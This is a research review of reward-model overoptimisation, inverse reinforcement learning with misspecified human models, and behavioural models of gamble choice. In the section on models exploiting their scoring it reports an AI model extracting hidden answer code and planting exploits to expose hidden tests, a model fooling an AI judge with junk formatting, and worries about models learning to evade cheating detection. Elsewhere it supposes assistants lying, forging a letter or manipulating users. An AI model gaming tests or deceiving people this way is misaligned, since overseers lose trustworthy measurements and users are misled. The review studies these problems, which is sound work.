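Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would reward length, and optimisation would then produce answers far too long to be useful. Length is a spurious feature, and the optimisation itself causes the distribution shift that exposes it. In the same way, an assistant that searches harder for ways to save time will eventually find the lies that were absent from its first year of approvals. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If independent, normally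 distributed noise made up half the variation in proxy scores, true reward would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy score.

### Larger models and more data

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues also tested whether extra training could replace extra data. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

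The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result covers only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards.

DPO and similar methods don't use a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

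More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on how much true reward a system can gain from a given amount of preference data:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling on the possible gain is 2.3σ, and allowing a divergence above about 2.6 does not raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the ceiling can rise to 4.2σ, which is less than double.

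The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real networks generalise better than this assumption allows, but the researchers still found that peak gains grew similarly slowly when they trained proxies of up to 4 billion weights on labels from a 70-billion-weight gold model and tested them on new prompts. The square root of log M fitted these gains well, but log M fitted them nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

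All these gold models are only stand-ins for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels people give and what they really want. A user's hasty approvals fall into that gap, so the measured curves probably understate the problem for values.

### Models that exploit their scoring

Capable models now exploit flawed scoring often enough to disrupt the tests that measure them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others,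 it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people at most a day, but 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

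The result shows how far passing the tests can differ from doing the task once a model is good at finding loopholes. It doesn't show what caused the cheating, and METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. METR was reassured that the cheating was obvious enough to detect, and would worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. The absence of detected cheating is also an imperfect measure, so Goodhart's law applies if developers optimise for it.

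### Gentler optimisation

Those who favour better optimisation could reply that developers can limit how hard they optimise, usually with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint:

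objective = proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The penalty, with strength γ, steers training towards flat regions, much as SAM does. If a proxy gives very different scores to two similar responses and true quality changes only gradually, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Avoiding regions where scores change this sharply should keep training where the proxy is accurate.

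They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, using a language model as judge. Without regularisation, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. A smaller model in the same set-up learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags. In preference training, a 3-billion-weight model's responses beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty.

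This is good evidence that a change in how training optimises can prevent a lot of damage without any model of people. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy may have regions that are flat but wrong, and that their method could favour those regions. "Approve what saves time" might well produce such a region. If the proxy gives every convenient lie a high score, however the assistant words it, nothing about the gradient would reveal the mistake.

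Other details of training also affect over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reduced over-optimisation in image generators by updating the network at each step of image generation and periodically resetting the most active neurons in part of the network. They tested this with image rewards, such as aesthetic scores, which are very different from honesty.

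### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust the scores on which they disagree. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes the common ways to combine them, such as taking the average or the worst score, and a cheaper alternative that averages the models' weights to make one more reliable model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the main rules for combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

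cautious reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−r/τ))

A very large τ gives the average score, and a τ near zero gives the lowest. In the restaurant example, doing nothing is worth 0. If one reward model scores the lie at 2 and another at −1, the average is 0.5, so the assistant would lie. With τ = 1, the cautious reward for lying is about −0.36, so the assistant does nothing.

The formula helps only because the second model penalises lying. If both models had learned from a record without lies and both gave this lie a score of 2, the cautious reward would be 2 for every τ. An ensemble can detect an error only if its members differ on it. Aouad and colleagues cite Jacob Eisenstein and others, who concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

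A system can also lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. Its predictions should be worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted the prediction error from the reward. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, first on problems of the same kind and then on BigBench-Hard, a set of quite different reasoning tasks.

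| How the system picks an answer | School mathematics, best n | School mathematics, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The pessimism penalty nearly removed the fall in performance on familiar problems and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones. It preserved the language model's existing abilities, but on BigBench-Hard the reward model provided no useful improvement, and the best policy was to ignore it and choose the most typical answer.

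*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset, which keeps a model close to its starting point, can also amplify reward hacking when the model later adapts online.

### The information that restraint does not supply

Pessimism, like a KL penalty, does not teach an assistant how honesty applies to banking. Honest and dishonest banking proposals are both unfamiliar to the assistant, so a strong enough penalty makes it reject them all.

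In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that if a very capable agent maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, a safe reward must contain at least D/q bits of information about what the designer wants. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal, and q is the highest chance that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits. An approval or rejection carries at most one bit, so the assistant's user would have to judge more than two million proposals.

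The result assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. In a second version, outcomes are grouped into known clusters, all outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and q becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If a few clusters were enough and the agent could nearly always reach them, the formula would require only a few bits. The requirement therefore depends heavily on how compact human values are, which the theorem does not establish. Supporters of learning from human text can also point out that such text contains far more than two million bits.

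Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimisation can help. Under a mild condition, even a small amount of information is enough to design a reward that leads to better results than acting without that information, if the agent optimises it weakly enough. This fits the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

Collecting new human judgements during optimisation can improve results in ways that limiting optimisation cannot. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide the same total distance d between k reward models, each trained on fresh feedback, the final true reward is b × d × log k higher than with one model. Going from one reward model to two would add as much as going from two to four. They did not test this, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

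### Over-optimising an inferred reward

Explicit human models are also subject to Goodhart's law, because a reward inferred from someone's choices is still an approximation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) warns that learned reward models can overfit their data and suggests estimating the models' uncertainty.

Suppose the assistant has inferred a 90% probability that its user cares only about saving time, and a 10% probability that she also cares about honesty. Its best honest plan is worth 5 either way. A wider search finds another plan, forging a doctor's letter, which is worth 20 if she cares only about time and −200 if she also cares about honesty. If the assistant keeps only the most probable reward function, it forges the letter. If it keeps both, the forgery has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, so it chooses the honest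 plan. It could also ask her whether she cares about honesty, as a robot in an assistance game has reason to do.

However, averaging over the possibilities once is not always enough. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies even to a reward that correctly averages over everything the designer has communicated, if the designer fixes that reward before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest that the agent keep updating its objective, ask about outcomes it is uncertain about, and learn what people want from the environment itself. The assistant would then treat the bank account as a reason to reconsider what its user wants. But if it assigns zero probability to her caring about honesty, it will still value the forged letter at 20 and have no reason to ask.

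## Can preferences be recovered when the human model is wrong?

An assistant that infers what its user wants from her behaviour needs a human model, and no such model will be exactly right. The assistant can't find and correct the model's mistakes from her behaviour alone, so it matters how much damage uncorrected mistakes do.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two functions. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner holds all her skills, habits and biases. Her policy π, which is what she does in every situation, is then

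π = p(R)

The assistant can observe π and wants to know R.

Suppose the user turns down every appointment that would require a lie. Let R give 1 to turning one down and −1 to accepting it. Three very different people would act this way:

- A rational person has the reward function R and picks the action with the highest reward.
- An anti-rational person has the reward function −R, so she would like to lie, but she always picks the action with the lowest reward.
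- An indifferent person gives everything a reward of 0 and turns the appointments down out of fixed habit.

The rational and anti-rational people behave identically in every situation because the action with the lowest value of −R is always the action with the highest value of R. The indifferent person's planner outputs π for every reward function, so her behaviour doesn't rule any of them out.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the assistant knows the user's policy π completely, including what the user would do in situations that never come up. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity in CoinRun, where moving the coin shows whether a player wants it, as long as we know she is competent. If she might be anti-rational, running straight to the coin could mean that she hates it.

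They use a result by Tom Everitt and others to show how much loss this ignorance can cause. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant can't tell which is which. Choosing wrongly loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. In general, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

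### Why simplicity does not settle it

Researchers usually get around results like this by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference doesn't exclude an anti-rational user, even though she sounds far-fetched. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the user's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour produce that policy when run together, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. The indifferent explanation is the policy program plus a few bits that set every reward to 0. Another empty explanation uses the policy program to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward. Both are therefore close to the shortest possible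 explanation. Adding two minus signs also turns any explanation (p, R) into (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward as its negative. The two versions produce the same policy and are almost the same length, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The result applies only to languages in which steps such as taking a maximum or changing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but neither seems to solve the problem.

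They suspect, but don't prove, that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than these empty ones. It would have to record, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what the user will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. It would also depend on who judges it, because people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. If the suspicion is wrong, the reasonable explanation would be only as short as the empty ones, so choosing the simplest explanation still wouldn't single it out.

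### A preference and a bias in the same choice

Ordinary choice data have the same problem. Suppose the user picks option A over option B 73% of the time, which under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 means that A's reward is 1 higher. Now allow for a bias:

log-odds of choosing A = (reward of A − reward of B) + bias towards A

If she prefers A by 1 and has no bias, the log-odds are 1, and she picks A 73% of the time. If she prefers B by 1 but has a bias of 2 towards A, the log-odds are −1 + 2 = 1, and she still picks A 73% of the time. She might have this bias because A is at the top of the screen and she often taps the first thing she sees. The assistant could learn from a million more choices of this kind that the sum is 1, but not how much of it comes from preference and how much from bias.

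The assistant could move A to the bottom. If position causes the bias, this would reverse the sign of the bias without changing her preference. A user who prefers A would still pick it 73% of the time, while the user who prefers B would have log-odds of −1 − 2 = −3 and pick A only 5% of the time.

This experiment works because we assumed that position affects her choices but isn't something she values. If she enjoyed choosing whatever is at the top, the 2 would be part of her preferences, and the same data would fit. Few people would interpret the effect of a screen layout that way. But when a user approves a small lie because it is convenient, people may well disagree about whether she made a mistake or showed what she cares about.

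### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible, and no observation can establish them. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone. Yet people regularly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

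If we make the fairly weak assumption that people usually do reasonably well at getting what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational explanation, in which the user does as badly as possible. But we still can't tell whether a particular hasty approval was a mistake.

Another way to choose between competing explanations of a person's behaviour is to look at how she reaches her decision. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her reasoning would distinguish the two motives, but an observer would need to know which part of her brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's confidence, which requires further assumptions about what the parts mean.

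The ambiguity also affects what an assistant might do to its user. Suppose it shows her manipulative advertisements and she buys the product. Her behaviour is consistent both with her having wanted the product and with the advertisements having overridden what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that assigns even a small probability to the explanation that she wanted it could gain, by its own calculation, from changing her into someone who is easier to satisfy.

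### How much a slightly wrong model costs

In practice, developers choose a human model and hope it is close enough. Hong and colleagues studied what happens when the model is close but not exact. They describe the reward with parameters θ, and the system chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely.

Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, any record and any assumed model. However small a KL divergence we allow, some true human model lies within that distance of the assumed one and yet leads to a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. For example, imagine people who choose a number between 0 and 1, with θ ranging from 0 for those who like low numbers to 1 for those who like high ones. The record contains one choice, 0.9, so the system infers a θ near 1. But suppose that people with the lowest θ have a quirk that makes them a billion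 times likelier to pick a number within a tiny distance of 0.9. If that distance is small enough, the quirk almost never affects a choice, and the assumed model is nearly perfect. Yet the quirk is by far the best explanation of the one recorded choice, so the right θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the record. They also prove a positive result:

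expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the true and assumed models

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the person visits. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

The bound holds only if a single θ fits the person's behaviour best, which assumes away the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Both the true and the assumed model must also be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as the constant c specifies. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

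They also bound the divergence for particular biases, such as caring too little about the future, but these bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound for this bias is 40, which is far too high to be reassuring.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grid mazes, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the system has to infer the pad's location. The researchers then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards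 the imitation. The inferred location became steadily more accurate, and no small error in the model led to a terrible inference.

This is good evidence that some natural biases are less dangerous than the worst case. But the system had to infer a single number, and each step brought its model closer to the right answer by design. Nobody knows how to move a model of moral judgement towards the truth in this way.

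Hong and colleagues also measured errors in θ rather than in the system's resulting behaviour. They explain that they can't bound performance in an unknown environment, because some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards. Unknown environments are the ones that matter for value generalisation.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate looked for conditions that cover every kind of mistake. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), they count an inferred reward as good enough if it is equivalent to the true one, for instance because it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that a wrong model is then harmless only if the person behaves exactly as that model predicts for some equivalent reward. (The model must also give a good enough reward when it is correct.)

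For example, someone with β = 2 and reward R behaves like someone with β = 1 and reward 2R. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, so a wrong β does no harm if it's off by the same factor everywhere. A wrong β did change the assistant's decision in the restaurant example, but the assistant had only one choice to learn from, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. The bias of 2 towards A is always harmful for the user who prefers B by 1, because she behaves as the Boltzmann model predicts for someone who prefers A, so her inferred ranking is reversed.

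The test of equivalence treats a tiny error and a disastrous one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the rankings agree. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used because a small error can reverse a preference. If honesty is worth 0.01 to the user and the assistant infers −0.01, the distance is tiny but the assistant has her preference backwards. Inferring 100 would give a much larger distance, even though the assistant would correctly infer that she values honesty. They also object that real data rarely identify a single reward, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds.

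Using the new distance, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This conflicts less than it seems to with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, because Skalse and Abate's conditions have to cover every way behaviour might depart from the model, however odd, while the experiments tried a few plausible ways. The experiments are somewhat reassuring for an assistant's developers if they have reason to think its user's biases resemble the ones tested.

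Even a correct human model can leave part of the reward undetermined. Given a correct Boltzmann model and unlimited data, a system can learn a reward that ranks policies correctly in the environment it observed. But Skalse and Abate note that rewards for events with zero probability in that environment can take any value without affecting the ranking. For example, before the assistant had access to a bank account, nothing its user did could make it transfer her savings. Its inferred reward could therefore give such a transfer any value and still fit everything she did.

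### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person's wishes easier rather than harder to infer, provided the robot models it correctly. They simulated people with many biases, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and calculated how well an ideal observer could work out each person's reward.

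A perfectly rational person picks the better of two options every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Someone who chooses according to the Boltzmann model picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so how often she picks it shows how strongly she prefers it. In small random environments, every bias tested except the version of loss aversion used had some setting at which an observer learned more from the biased person than from a rational one.

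The effect was large in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where guessing at random gives an average −log p of 1.386. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer scored 1.383 and had learned almost nothing, because the driver merged between two cars whichever reward function she had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the score improved to 0.690, because she went off the road to overtake only if she cared enough about speed.

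The advantage disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Assuming Boltzmann choice when the person had a different bias did far more harm than the bias itself, and could leave the robot worse off than if it had kept its initial beliefs. In one maze, a short-sighted person goes to a small nearby reward because she never considers the larger one further away. A robot that assumes she compared them concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

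But an imperfect model can still help. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even without knowing its strength, and a robot that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. If this carries over to people, a system that knows its user makes hasty decisions on Fridays could improve its inferences about what she wants without measuring exactly how hasty she is.

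These were simulations, and Chan and colleagues explain why a test on people would be difficult. To score the inferences, experimenters would need to know what each participant really wants. They would have to infer that from what participants do or say, which requires a human model that might itself be wrong.

### The wrong set of options

A system can also be wrong about which options the person considered, as with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes, based on whether the person could have chosen the best option and how her options overlapped with those the robot assumed. They tested each class on 24 random cases in mazes with patches of lava, and measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options.

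The median loss was zero in every class, so a wrong set often caused no loss. But the average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's options plus a better one she had missed, as with the peanuts. The average was 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the best option was again missing from her set but the robot's set also lacked some of her options.

In this last class, a robot can infer the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other bad route and believes she could have taken several shorter, safer ones. Her choice looks like the worst one available, so the robot concludes that she prefers long routes with lava. As in the (−p, −R) mistake, the robot gets the reward backwards, but here it assumes she is sensible and makes the mistake because it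 is wrong about her options.

Freedman and colleagues prove that a robot's mistake about which options a person had causes zero expected loss if she would make the same choice from either set of options, and each set is equally likely to be hers or the robot's. They suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes the worst class of mistake less likely. This wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the robot already assumed too many. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumed set with the person when her choice looks unrealistic.

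### Learning the biases from data

Listing biases by hand will miss some, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a neural network could learn them. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that instead assumes she overvalues immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

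Shah and colleagues trained a network to act as the planner p, which takes a maze and a reward function and outputs behaviour. Once the network is accurate, the system can keep the network's weights fixed and use gradient descent to find the rewards that best explain what a person did.

Because of the theorem, they couldn't infer both how a person plans and what she wants without making assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which they admit is a strong assumption, since people often have different biases in different tasks. They then tried adding each of two further assumptions. In one version, the system knows what the person wanted in 7,000 mazes, uses those to learn a model of how she plans (her "planner"), and infers her rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it knows none of her rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It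 first trains the planner on a simulated optimal person, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The researchers tested both on 12 simulated people, some biased, some noisy and some both. The table shows what share of the possible reward an optimal agent obtained when it used the inferred rewards. It also shows how often the learned planner and rewards predicted an optimal person's moves after the walls had changed.

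| Method | Reward obtained, average of 12 people | Reward obtained, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner from an arbitrary start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

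Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. The last row matters most for the dispute about prediction and values. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the system predicted moves in new mazes better than any other method in the table, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. The prediction scores need careful interpretation because a person often has several equally good moves, but the theorem would lead us to expect the collapse in reward.

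Learning also had a drawback, because a network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed an optimal person, the reward obtained for such a person rose to 98.1%. The exact model also obtained between 87.5% and 98.9% for people who were biased but not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. In these mazes, it is often enough to find out where someone ends up. For some of the noisy people, however, the exact model obtained only 8.7%. The researchers conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems need to combine learning with known facts about human biases.

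That judgement dates from 2019, and planning networks may have improved since. Better networks would reduce the approximation error, but the method would still need the assumptions. A narrower approach has less to learn because it assumes more. Hong and colleagues cite work by Siddharth Reddy and others, who assumed that people plan sensibly but misunderstand how their surroundings work. Learning what people misunderstood made the inferred rewards more accurate.

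### The same gap on the optimisation side

Choosing a better optimiser has a similar problem. The optimiser that ignored time saved worked only because someone had decided that time saved should not count, just as a human model separates preferences from biases only because someone has decided what counts as a bias.

The gaps differ in how much data can help close them. If the user gave verdicts on all 1,024 kinds of proposal, any optimiser that fitted them would predict her verdicts perfectly, and a bias towards simple rules could reduce the number of verdicts needed. But even complete knowledge of her behaviour, combined with a bias towards simplicity, would not show which of her verdicts were mistakes.

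Developers who train directly on approvals are still choosing a human model, because treating each approval as correct assumes a rational planner. Those who rely on pretrained language models have a better argument, because human text is full of people explaining each other's mistakes, and a network could learn the shared normative assumptions from it without anyone specifying them. That would meet Armstrong and Mindermann's requirement, since such text contains judgements about behaviour as well as behaviour. But developers would still be assuming that these judgements are sound, and where people disagree about whether a choice was a mistake, developers can't determine from the text alone whose judgement to use.

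## Do explicit human models hold up better in new situations?

A human model can be wrong in detail and still carry over to new situations better than a network that learned from data alone. Researchers have compared the two mostly on gambles, because they can invent thousands of new ones and pay people to choose between them. A few experiments test agents that have to act alongside a person.

### Choosing by imagining outcomes

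For decades, most models of choice between gambles were variants of prospect theory. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a research community can keep to one set of assumptions for that long even when other assumptions would predict better. Its evidence is an open prediction competition that Ido Erev and colleagues held in 2015. The organisers deliberately included problems that show the effects prospect theory describes. But no model based on prospect theory reached the top ten, according to Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. The winner was a small extension of the organisers' own baseline, BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools).

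BEAST assumes that a person judges a gamble partly by a good estimate of its average payoff and partly by a few outcomes that come to mind. She chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(average payoff of A − average payoff of B) + (mean imagined outcome of A − mean imagined outcome of B) + noise > 0

The imagined outcomes come from four "sampling tools". One draws outcomes with their real probabilities, and another treats all outcomes as equally likely. Of the two cruder tools, one records only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and the other uses only the worst outcome.

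The user's bet, an even chance of winning £60 or losing £40, is worth £10 on average. Suppose she imagines two outcomes, one with the worst-case tool and one with the real probabilities, and adds their average to that £10. The worst case is −£40. If the other outcome is also −£40, the total is 10 − 40 = −£30 and she refuses. If it is £60, the two outcomes average £10, the total is £20 and she accepts. Without noise, half of the people who think this way would refuse, so the model can predict refusals without assuming that losses count double.

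BEAST predicts what share of people will choose each gamble by simulating 4,000 choosers. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that these choosers differ in how many outcomes they imagine, which tools they favour and how noisy their decisions are.

### What theory is worth as data grow

Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to give a neural network some information about how people choose before training it on real choices. They generated about 100,000 gamble problems, used BEAST to predict people's choices, and trained the network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained it on real choices in very small steps, to preserve what it had learned from BEAST.

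The 2015 competition had 60 training problems and 30 test problems. Ordinary machine learning on the raw numbers had a mean squared error of at least 0.055 between the predicted and observed shares, so a typical prediction was off by more than 23 percentage points. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099 (about 10 points), and the network pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.0053 (about 7 points).

Sixty problems is very little data, so Bourgin and colleagues also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems. They kept a fifth of the problems for testing and varied how much of the rest they used for training. With 1% of it, about 100 problems, the network pretrained on BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for a network that started from random weights. With all of it, about 10,400 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. Pretraining on BEAST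 helped a lot when there was little data, but with the full training set the network could learn nearly everything the theory offered from the data alone.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) took the argument for large datasets further in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They wrote theories of choice as neural networks with built-in restrictions, such as that people value each gamble separately, and then loosened the restrictions. With enough data, the looser networks predicted better, and the best ones let the value of a gamble depend on the alternative. The researchers then found a compact model that mixes two value curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it predicted nearly as well. So models trained on a large dataset can predict choices better than existing theories do, and can also help researchers write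 a better theory.

But in these comparisons, the gambles and the people in the test data came from the same sources as those in the training data. *Modelling dataset bias* examined what happens when the people change. In choices13k, a dataset of online workers' choices, people often failed to pick the clearly better gamble, and their choices were closer to an even split than in laboratory data. The paper attributes this to noisier decisions. Among models not trained on choices13k, a network trained on laboratory data, with an explicit model of the extra noise added, predicted these choices best.

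That is one of the few cases where an explicit account of human error helped with a real distribution shift. It also resembles the problem of the user's Friday approvals, because the gambles were similar but people chose with a different degree of care.

### Hybrids and the number of people a model is worth

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second competition, held in 2018. Competitors could train on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 others, which the organisers kept secret until after the deadline. The winning entry, by Bourgin and four co-authors, was a hybrid that used gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs included BEAST's prediction for each problem and features based on BEAST's parts, such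 as which gamble would turn out better most of the time.

The organisers measured models by their "equivalent number of observations", the number of people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. If people split evenly between two options and each chooses once, the average of n people's choices estimates the true share with an expected squared error of 0.25/n. For 25 people that is 0.01, so a model with a squared error of 0.01 has an equivalent number of observations of 25.

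The winner was worth 23.7 people. The best entry without machine learning, which relied heavily on BEAST, came second with 22.7, and the difference was well within chance. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th and was worth 15.2 people. The winning model predicted worse when Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's prediction or the separate features.

The organisers also compared BEAST with prospect theory on 48 test problems that gave people all the probabilities and no feedback, the kind of problem prospect theory was designed for. BEAST was worth 15.24 people and the best version of prospect theory 7.24. Machine-learning models that used each theory's prediction as one input were worth 16.75 and 7.57 people respectively. The organisers had fitted BEAST to more data, including choices with feedback, which may account for some of its lead. Still,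 advice to use an explicit human model is not enough without saying which one, because prospect theory, the better-known model, was worth about half as many people as BEAST.

Later versions of the work call the hybrid BEAST-GB and address the argument from large datasets more directly. The 2024 version of *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* reports that BEAST-GB outperformed deep learning on large datasets and generalised to new experimental contexts. The version published in 2025 adds that BEAST-GB's predictions for new contexts were more accurate than direct extrapolation from choices people made in other contexts. Testing in new contexts gives better evidence about new situations than testing on more gambles from the same experiment, though the new contexts still involved choices between gambles.

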